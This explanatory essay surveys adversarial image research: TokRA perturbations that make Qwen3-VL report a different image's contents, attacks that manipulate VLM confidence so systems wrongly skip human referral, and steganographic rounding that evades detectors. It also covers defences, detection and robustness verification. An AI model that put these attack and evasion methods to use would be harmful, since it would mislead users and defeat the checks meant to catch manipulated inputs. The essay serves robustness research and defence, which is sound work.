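
### TokRA: replacing what the model sees

*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) measured how much an image has to change before Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, reports the contents of a different image. Its white-box attack, TokRA, adjusts the pixels until each visual token resembles the one at the same position in a target image. Visual tokens are the vectors that the model computes from small blocks of the image and passes to its language part. The attack uses no question or answer text, so the result isn't tied to a particular prompt.

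The evaluation uses 8-bit images. After the search, the program rounds each image's pixel values and saves it as a PNG, at a size that Qwen3-VL accepts without further resizing. For video, it rounds the altered frames and saves them losslessly. The published success rates were therefore measured on the saved files.

Strict success requires the model to name the target object, answer yes when asked whether it is present, and answer no when asked about the original object. Each question starts a new conversation. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the answers, and nobody compared its judgments with human ones. The table gives the results for 469 pairs of images and 128 pairs of short videos.

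| Budget (grey levels) | Images: strict success | Images: target confirmed | Video: strict success | Video: target confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost none | – | 35.9% | 70.3% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 63.3% | 90.6% |
| 4 | 38.2% | 80.6% | – | – |
| 8 | 64.4% | 98.3% | – | – |
| 16 | 72% | – | – | – |

The image result at 4 grey levels is 179 successes out of 469 (38.2%), and the video result at 1 grey level is 46 out of 128. With so few videos, the true video rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 45%. Qwen2.5-VL, an older model in the same family, gave similar results for images, with 33.0% strict success at 4 grey levels. An attacker could exceed 38.2% at that budget. Qwen3-VL receives four sets of visual tokens, and a variant of the attack that aligned only three of them reached 50.1%.

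With a budget of one grey level, each value in a saved frame is either unchanged or one level higher or lower. TokRA limits each change to ε · tanh(w), where w starts at 0 and moves by roughly 0.01 per step for 500 steps. At ε = 1, a change survives rounding only if w passes 0.55, which takes about 55 steps in the same direction. Rounding therefore removes the changes whose direction kept reversing during the search and increases the others to a full grey level. The remaining changes were enough to replace the content of more than a third of the videos. Carlini and Wagner had fooled Inception v3 with changes this small, but an attack on a classifier has to change only one label.

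The reason video is so much easier to attack than still images remains uncertain. One possible reason, which Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar point out, is that the videos and images come from different collections. The number of frames explains little, since strict success at 2 grey levels stayed between 55% and 63% whether the model sampled 4 frames or 20. Another possible reason is that Qwen3-VL processes frames in pairs. In a video, the attacker can alter the two frames of a pair separately, while a still image fills a pair by itself.

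At 4 grey levels, 42.4% of the image pairs counted as failures even though the model confirmed the target, because they failed one or both of the other two requirements. Even complete successes can mix the two scenes. In one, the model described the target's tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the original photograph of a dog. Rounding might therefore turn a complete replacement into a partial one without bringing back the original description.

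### A check that comes before rounding

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar also ran PGD to make the model write the target object's name. Before each step, their program checks whether every token of that name already has the highest score. If so, it stops and saves the image. TokRA has no such check and always runs for 500 steps.

The check uses the floating-point image, so passing it doesn't establish that the saved image works. The target word may be only slightly ahead of other words when the check passes, and rounding can reverse that. The step size makes a reversal more likely. PGD here changes each value by half a grey level per step, so when it stops, many values may lie exactly halfway between two whole numbers, such as at 128.5, where the rounding error is largest.

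An image that passes the check can also fail for reasons unrelated to rounding. The check covers only the tokens of the target name and uses one prompt, so the model might continue with other words or still answer yes when asked about the original object. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar therefore count successes using only the model's answers to the saved image. PGD's strict success rate stayed around 24% from 4 to 16 grey levels, largely because the model kept reporting the original object. Zhang et al. do not report how many images passed the check and then failed after saving, so the share of failures due to rounding is unknown.

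### Why the test leaves out compression and rescaling

Earlier attacks of this kind mostly used perturbation budgets of 8 to 16 grey levels. Part of such a budget changes the model's output, and part is a margin so that the image also works on other models or after processing. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar wanted to measure only the first part, so they attacked the model whose parameters they had and did not require the image to survive compression or rescaling. They describe the result as the size of perturbation needed to replace the content, and explicitly not as the size needed for an attack that someone could deploy.

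This design is sensible for measuring robustness, and it shows that a budget of 4 grey levels or less isn't automatically safe. But it provides little evidence about whether the attacks would work on a website that compresses or resizes its uploads. The video figure is the furthest from ordinary use, because common video formats compress heavily and TokRA alters only the frames that the model is due to sample. A different sampling rate can select frames that the attack left unaltered.

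### Answers that have to stay the same

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) built an attack that changes a model's confidence in its answer without changing the answer. Some systems use that confidence to decide whether to accept an answer or refer the question to a person. The attacker knew which answers were right and could change pixel values by at most 8 grey levels. This was enough to make four open models generally more confident in their wrong answers than in their correct ones. Before the attack, a correct answer had a 72% to 83% chance of receiving more confidence than a wrong one, depending on the model and question set. Afterwards, the chance was 9% or less. These figures are medians over seven ways of measuring confidence.

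Their protocol treats the saved file as the object to test:

1. Keep every intermediate image within the budget and the valid range of colours.
2. Consider only images for which each token of the original answer leads the runner-up by a logit of at least 1, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable.
3. Store the selected image with 8-bit values.
4. Generate the whole answer again with greedy decoding, and reject the image if the text differs by a single byte.

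Of 12,000 answers, 11,959 were byte-for-byte identical, including all 4,000 answers to yes-or-no questions. The lowest rate of identical answers was 98.7%, for one model's answers to open-ended questions, where more varied wording leaves more room for a change.

This is good evidence that generated text can survive rounding, at least when the attacker reserves a margin for it. But the test is easier than TokRA's, because the text that had to survive was the model's own answer to the unaltered photograph. Rounding that weakens the perturbation moves the image back towards that photograph, which helps preserve that answer but works against an attacker who wants a new one.

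The stored files also provide a rare count of perturbations that disappeared entirely. In 7,042 of 120,000 results (5.9%), Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that the search had changed the image but rounding left a file identical to the original, despite a budget of 8 grey levels. For some images, any larger change may have altered the answer, so the best permitted image was almost the same as the original. The count comes from a version of the rule under which each token only had to lead by any amount, and it doesn't show how many other attacks lost part of their effect.

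### Reproducing the file and rereading it

Running the confidence attack twice with the same random seed doesn't always produce the same image. The computation is reproducible to the last bit for InternVL3.5-2B, but the other three models use a faster routine for attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. This routine can add numbers in a different order each time, which can slightly change the total because floating-point addition rounds at each step. A signed-gradient attack magnifies the difference because, if a gradient entry close to zero changes sign, that colour value moves a full step the other way.

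Repeating a run on these models therefore produces a different valid 8-bit image, although Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that the scores and conclusions stayed stable. Across three seeds, two of which used new samples of questions, the standard deviation of the main measure never exceeded 0.046. The code and the seed are enough to reproduce the statistics, but checking a particular image requires the stored file.

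The same 8-bit file can also give different results in separate computations. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) studied massive activations, which are internal values thousands of times larger than is typical. Across eight models, a white-box attack with a budget of one grey level created such a value on 53% to 100% of the images that lacked one, judged on the saved 8-bit image. When the team passed the successful files for three Qwen3-VL models through a separate computation, 38 of 40, 33 of 38 and 37 of 40 still produced a massive activation. The other ten files did not, although their pixels were unchanged.

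The same experiments show that a change of one grey level can transform part of a model's internal state without changing its short answers. Across all the attacks in the study, including some with larger budgets, the models' yes-or-no answers stayed the same on 93% to 100% of attempts. Accuracy on open-ended questions changed by 0.6 to 4.9 percentage points. The attack didn't aim to change the answers, so these figures aren't an upper bound on what an attacker could do.

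### The missing comparison

None of these studies reports attack success on the same images before and after saving, and no other vision-language study from 2026 appears to either. The loss from rounding is therefore unmeasured for current models. Indirect evidence from TokRA's success on saved files and the 11,959 preserved answers suggests that rounding does little harm to an attack with a budget of several grey levels, provided the attack changes the general meaning of the answer and succeeds with some margin. The sensitivity of generated text matters more when the attacker needs exact wording or stops at the first success.

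Asking the same questions about TokRA's floating-point images could fill much of this gap. The test would need a control that classifier tests can usually omit, because a vision-language model's text may change between two runs on identical input. Each array and each file should go through the model twice, with the same number format and batch size. If 8% of successes disappear when the same array runs again and 10% disappear when the file replaces it, rounding explains little of the loss. Evaluators would also have to score wording and meaning separately, because an attack whose file produces a different sentence with the same meaning has failed only if the attacker wanted the exact wording.

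## What whole-number pixels mean for defences, detection and robustness proofs

Saving an image as an 8-bit file undoes many weak attacks. A defender might hope to undo more by rounding images to far fewer than 256 levels before passing them to the model.

### Rounding to fewer levels

Bit-depth reduction keeps b bits of each colour value instead of eight. The step between levels grows to s = 256/2ᵇ, and a stored value i becomes

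i′ = s · ⌊i/s⌋ + s/2

where ⌊ ⌋ drops the fraction. At 3 bits, s is 32 and eight levels remain, from 16 to 240. For a value of 100, ⌊100/32⌋ is 3, so the result is 3 × 32 + 16 = 112. Every value from 96 to 127 becomes 112. The table shows what happens when an attack raises three such values by 8.

| Original value | At 3 bits | After the attack | At 3 bits | Change the model sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
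| 100 | 112 | 108 | 112 | 0 |
| 112 | 112 | 120 | 112 | 0 |
| 122 | 112 | 130 | 144 | 32 |

The filter removes the first two changes and makes the third four times as large. The original values can lie anywhere between two thresholds, as with low-frequency JPEG coefficients, so an increase of 8 crosses a threshold about a quarter of the time. The average change is still 8, but the distortion doubles to 16. On a linear model, the filter would therefore not weaken the attack on average, and an attacker who knows the thresholds could avoid changing values that can't reach one.

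Real networks aren't linear, and the filter also changes each value in the picture itself by up to 16 grey levels. A perturbation that works on the unfiltered picture may therefore fail on the filtered one, which is probably why filters of this kind often work well against attackers who don't know about them.

### Early results and the attacks that followed

Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019), in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, describe several earlier defences. Feature squeezing (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) runs the model on both the image and a version with fewer colour levels, and rejects the image if the two predictions differ too much. Also in 2017, Guo and colleagues trained networks on transformed images and tested them against attackers who knew the network but not the transformation. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value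 with a string of binary digits.

These filters block the gradient, as rounding does. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced the missing gradient with an approximation and defeated both thermometer encoding and Guo and colleagues' transformations. An attacker can try to beat feature squeezing another way, by searching for an image that gets the same wrong label with and without the filter.

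Panda and colleagues trained networks on images with reduced bit depth instead of adding a filter afterwards. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unperturbed images was 88.9% at 8 bits, 86.6% at 3 bits and 82% at 2 bits. Under FGSM attacks, the 2-bit network still classified about 79% of images correctly at budgets of 8 and 16 grey levels. At a budget of 32, accuracy fell below 10% for all the other versions.

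Panda and colleagues assume that the attacker knows about the reduction, which makes their test stricter than Guo and colleagues'. But FGSM takes only one step, and doubling its budget should have done more damage. This may be because the attack changes an image that already has 2-bit values and the system then reduces it again, in which case a change of 16 from the middle of a 64-level interval always disappears. An attacker who starts from the 8-bit photograph doesn't have this problem, because many of its values lie near a threshold. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well a 2-bit network would resist a multi-step attack.

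### Dithering in front of a current image model

The 2026 paper *Dithering Defense*, by Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, revives the idea for DINOv2, whose users usually can't afford to retrain it. Dithering rounds each colour value to the nearest of K levels and passes the error on to neighbouring pixels. With K = 3, the levels are 0, 127.5 and 255. A value of 100 becomes 127.5, which is 27.5 too high, so the algorithm subtracts parts of that error from pixels it hasn't yet processed. It subtracts 7/16 of the error from the pixel to the right, so if that pixel was also 100, the algorithm treats it as 88. The average colour of an area thus stays close to the original, although every value is far from its original value. A blur can then smooth out the speckle.

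The experiments used a small version of DINOv2 and a budget of 3 grey levels. Most attacks ignored the filter. The strongest of these, SIA, averages gradients over randomly resized, flipped and rotated copies so that its perturbation survives processing. In a second set of tests, the attacker also simulated rounding to a few levels during the search, using straight-through gradients. The table gives classification accuracy on PascalVOC photographs.

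| Filter | No attack | PGD, unaware | SIA, unaware | SIA with simulated rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | – |
| Plain rounding, 3 levels | 85.9% | 80.1% | 65.7% | – |
| Dithering, 2 levels | 27.5% | 29.2% | 27.8% | – |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Dithering, 5 levels | 94.2% | 78.4% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| Dithering, 20 levels | 94.9% | 7.9% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
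| Blur only | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% | 77.3% |

Three levels give the best compromise, since the filter destroys the picture along with the perturbation at two levels and leaves the attack almost intact at 20. Passing on the error helps, because plain rounding to three levels does worse in every column. Blurring alone accounts for much of the protection in the last row.

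The filter also reduces accuracy on harder tasks. On unaltered pictures, three-level dithering lowered the accuracy of PaliGemma, a vision-language model, from 77.1% to 69.2% for questions with answers other than yes, no or a number.

### Why an unaware attacker proves little

Mirroring, another filter from the same experiments, shows the difficulty. DINOv2 can also search a collection for pictures of the same building, and PGD cut its score on this task from 84.5 out of 100 to 0.5. Flipping the attacked pictures left to right raised the score to 82.0. A mirror image keeps every colour value, so the perturbation is still at full strength, but in places where it has little effect on the model. Mirroring is still a poor defence, because an attacker who knew of it would compute the gradient for the mirrored picture.

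The filter and the model together form a new system, so an attack that doesn't account for the filter tests whether a perturbation made for the model alone also works on the combined system. As with JPEG compression, a filter can score well on this test and still fail almost completely against an attacker who knows the filter.

The second set of tests for dithering was meant to close this gap, but the attack looks weak. As described, it simulated the rounding but not the blur, even though a blur is a simple weighted average with an exact gradient. This omission probably explains why simulating the rounding lowered accuracy by only about two points wherever the filter included a blur.

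When the attack rounded to three levels at every step, exactly as the defence does, the dithered and blurred model scored 89.9%, up from 79.6% under the unaware attack and almost as high as with no attack. An attacker with more knowledge should do at least as well as one with less, so the search must have failed. It also failed on the unprotected model, where rounding at every step raised accuracy from 0.4% to 91.6%. The most effective of the ten attack settings lowered the defended model's accuracy to 77.3%. This is an upper limit on its accuracy against a capable attacker, which could be much lower.

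### Looking for values off the grid

Whole-number pixels might instead help a system recognise an attack. If a service accepts arrays of numbers between 0 and 1, it can multiply each value v by 255 and flag the image when

|255v − round(255v)| > 0.001

for any value. Float32 errors are much smaller than this tolerance, and a random fraction has only a 0.2% chance of passing, so an unrounded attack that changes thousands of values will practically always trigger the alarm. The service must undo any normalisation first. It must also know that its honest users send raw pixel values, because resizing an ordinary photograph as a floating-point array produces fractions too.

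The check cannot detect 8-bit adversarial images, because every image that arrives as an 8-bit file passes it. This includes images from BIM, from guided rounding and from any attack that survives ordinary rounding. An attacker who can supply arrays can also pass by rounding them first. The check is more useful for auditing a benchmark, where it shows how many of the published "adversarial images" cannot be stored in an 8-bit file.

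### Looking for changes of one grey level

An 8-bit adversarial image can still carry statistical traces of the perturbation. Researchers in steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages in pictures, have worked on a similar problem for decades, because a common way to hide a message is to raise or lower selected colour values by one grey level.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph mostly have similar values, so a filter can remove most of the picture and leave what can't be predicted from the surrounding pixels. One filter from this field multiplies a pixel by −4, its four side neighbours by 2 and its four corner neighbours by −1, then adds the results. In a flat patch where every value is 120, the sum is 0 everywhere. If one value rises to 121, the sum becomes −4 at that pixel, 2 at its side neighbours and −1 at its corner neighbours. In grass or hair, the sums are already large, so the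 same change hardly stands out. Thousands of unusual values shift the statistics of the whole image, though a single one doesn't prove that the image was altered.

Bonnet and colleagues explain that older detectors feed large sets of such statistics to a simple classifier, while newer ones are neural networks designed to preserve faint, fine-grained signals. They trained three detectors on 15,651 pairs of ImageNet pictures, each pair containing an original and a version attacked with FGSM. SRM uses 34,671 statistics of an image's brightness, SCRMQ1 uses 18,157 statistics of its colours, and SRNet is a neural network. Bonnet and colleagues then set each detector to raise a false alarm on 5% of unaltered images and tested it on four attacks against EfficientNet-b0.

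| Attack (8-bit images) | Fools the classifier | Caught by SRM | Caught by SCRMQ1 | Caught by SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| PGD (Euclidean) | 88.0% | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| C&W | 89.7% | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| DDN | 83.2% | 79.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |

SRNet detected the three attacks it had never seen as well as it detected FGSM. Its result on PGD is the most impressive, because those images had an average distortion of only about 0.22 grey levels, so at most about 7,000 of an image's 150,528 values can have changed. If the classifier and SRNet fail independently, a PGD image gets past both 5.9% of the time.

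Bonnet and colleagues then tested the detectors on images made with their steganographic rounding. The least detectable version fooled the classifier just as often, but SRNet detected only 20.7% of the images instead of 93.3%. About 70% fooled both the classifier and SRNet. The average distortion rose to 0.60 grey levels, which was still invisible. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that steganography helps the attacker more than the defender.

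That conclusion may be premature, because SRNet had not been trained on images of the new kind. This time the defender didn't know the attacker's method. Bonnet and colleagues leave retraining to future work, so neither 93% nor 21% measures how well a detector would do when both sides adapt.

The false alarms would also matter in practice. If one upload in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches 93.3% of attacks would find 933 of them among a million uploads but also flag 49,950 harmless pictures, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

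### What a proof over real values covers

Attacks can show that a model is vulnerable but not that it is safe. A verifier tries to prove that no image within a given budget changes the label. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the standard definitions, in which a verifier is sound if every claim it accepts is true, and complete if it accepts every true claim. When a complete verifier fails to prove robustness, a counterexample must exist, and many verifiers return one.

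Most verifiers reason about a box of real numbers around the original image x:

F(z) = F(x) for every z with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in every position i

The 8-bit images within the budget are the whole-number points in this box, so a proof for the box also covers them, but a proof for those images may not cover the whole box. Suppose an image has a single value, 128, and a model classifies it as "cat" below 128.4 and "dog" above. With ε = 0.5, the real number 128.45 is a counterexample, but 128 is the only whole number in range, so no 8-bit image is misclassified. With ε = 1, 128.45 is still a counterexample, but the 8-bit value 129 is also in range and is misclassified. In both cases, 128.45 rounds to 128, which the model classifies correctly. So a counterexample that stops working when rounded doesn't show whether the model is robust to 8-bit images.

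| Result over real values | What follows for 8-bit images |
|---|---|
| Proof that no counterexample exists within ε | No 8-bit image within ε changes the label |
| Counterexample with whole-number values | An 8-bit adversarial image exists |
| Counterexample with fractional values | Nothing, until someone searches the grid |
| An attack found no counterexample | Nothing |

If the budget isn't a whole number of grey levels, a verifier can round it down without excluding any 8-bit images. For example, an MNIST budget of 76.5 grey levels can become 76, which makes the proof easier. If the budget is below one grey level, the only 8-bit image it allows is the original, so every model is robust on 8-bit images, even if real-valued perturbations within the same budget can fool it.

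### The verifiers in the 2019 audit

Bu and colleagues put the counterexamples from their six verification tools, all run on MNIST, through the same conversion test as the attacks. DeepPoly doesn't produce attacks, so they compared its results at budgets of 76.5 and 76 grey levels.

| Tool | Before conversion | After conversion | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | 42% | 0% | 100 images |
| Planet | 100% | 46% | 20 images |
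| DeepPoly | 45% | 44% | Two budgets compared |
| DeepGo | 25.4% | 25.2% | 1,000 images made from one |
| DLV | 90% | 90% | 20 images |
| SafeCV | 100% | 100% | 100 images |

DLV and SafeCV lose nothing in conversion because they search only among pixel values that survive it. SafeCV sets each altered pixel to its minimum or maximum value. DeepPoly's figures are presumably the share of images it couldn't prove robust, and that share would fall slightly as the box shrinks. Either Planet's 46% or the count of 20 images is wrong, because 46% of 20 is 9.2.

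The audit's most striking result is that all 42 of MIPVerify's counterexamples failed after conversion to 8-bit images. Unrelated rounding errors would have undone only about half of them, so the conversion must have weakened nearly all of them in the same way, for instance by shrinking every perturbation.

MIPVerify's answers on those 42 images were correct for the network as a function of real numbers, because real-valued counterexamples did exist. For a system that reads 8-bit files, the tool can prove that no image within the budget fools the system, but a fractional counterexample doesn't show whether an 8-bit one exists. A complete verifier would have to determine that. Bu and colleagues therefore reclassify five verifiers, including MIPVerify, Planet and ReluVal, from complete to incomplete for practical image classifiers. They also warn that a spurious counterexample may prevent a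 verifier from proving robustness for a classifier that is robust to every valid image.

### Proofs over whole-number images

Trying every 8-bit image is infeasible, because even a budget of one grey level allows up to 3⁷⁸⁴ versions of a 784-pixel MNIST picture, a number with 375 digits. Integer programming is a better method. If a solver returns a counterexample with a pixel value of 128.45, it can split the problem into one case where that value is at most 128 and another where it is at least 129, which excludes the fractional point from both. Repeating the split eventually produces either a whole-number counterexample or a proof that none exists, though this may take far too long.

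*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) applies this approach to networks whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose neurons output one of two values. The networks' inputs are multiples of 1/255, so each pixel corresponds to a whole-number variable between 0 and 255. This restriction also makes the problem easier to state exactly. A neuron in the first layer switches on when a weighted sum of pixels reaches a threshold. With these weights, the sum is always a multiple of 1/255, so there is a gap between the largest sum that leaves the neuron off and the smallest that turns it on.

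Previous solvers treated each of the nine wrong digits as a separate problem. Kim and Luedtke combine these into one problem and add constraints layer by layer, for example by proving that certain neurons can't change within the budget. This budget limits the sum of all changes to the picture, measured here in grey levels. Kim and Luedtke tested nine networks on ten images each, one per digit, with an hour for each attempt.

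| Neurons in each hidden layer | Error on test images | Average proven budget, separate problems | Average proven budget, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 7.5% | 1,844 | 1,844 |
| 300, 200, 100 | 3.7% | 752 | 1,390 |
| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 2.3% | 163 | 989 |

A total change of 989 grey levels could turn almost four pixels from black to white, or change every pixel by a little over one level on average. On the largest network, the new constraints cut the typical solving time from 1,184 to 68 seconds. The guarantees cover exactly the images that a file can hold. But the networks are tiny, and an Inception-sized image has more than 300 times as many input values as an MNIST digit, so the method is far from covering current image models.

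### Rounding inside the network

Even with whole-number inputs, a robustness proof can be correct for the mathematical model but wrong for the program that runs it. Most proofs assume real arithmetic, while deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so the result can depend on the number format and the order of operations. In an example from Szász and colleagues, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested missed this.

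Earlier work found smaller discrepancies. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers. They first adjusted the brightness of a test image, so their counterexamples lay outside the region that the verifier had certified around the original image. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports counterexamples inside the certified region of unaltered test images.

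Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label, has the same problem. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives an example where the method certifies a distance of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies at 0.8. On quantised inputs such as 8-bit images, the paper's corrected version runs at essentially the same speed as the original, and its certificates were very similar for the classifiers tested.

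Binarised networks avoid most of these errors because they need only whole-number sums. But Kim and Luedtke's proofs still depend on a commercial solver, and Szász and colleagues point out that some solvers use shortcuts that can make a proof unsound. Another option is to verify the program code itself, including its floating-point operations. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), tools for this don't scale well to large networks, and attempts to use them have had mixed results.

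Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested directly whether these errors matter for 8-bit images. The certifier in question uses a number L, the Lipschitz constant, that limits how fast one label's lead over another can change with distance. It certifies an image if

lead over each other label > L · ε

Murray first searched among all float32 inputs and found false certificates for three networks, but only at distances of up to about 0.000002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two different 8-bit images are at least 1/255, or 0.0039, apart, about 2,000 times as far. Murray then searched only 8-bit images, at the distances researchers normally use for these networks, and found no false certificate for any ordinarily trained network. Rounding errors there are tiny, and most images pass the test by a wide margin.

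Someone who controls the network's weights can change that. Murray added a huge constant inside an MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the next layer. The two cancel out in real arithmetic, so the change didn't affect the certifier's analysis, but floating-point arithmetic leaves a large rounding error. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those approved images, the search found an 8-bit image within the certified distance that the running network classified differently. The same change produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images.

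The certificates for these networks were wrong even though the pixel values were whole numbers, so limiting a proof to 8-bit inputs doesn't protect it against a tampered model. Murray's own certifier adds an upper limit on the network's rounding error to the test. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per image. The stricter test rejects few valid certificates, except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of those certificates.
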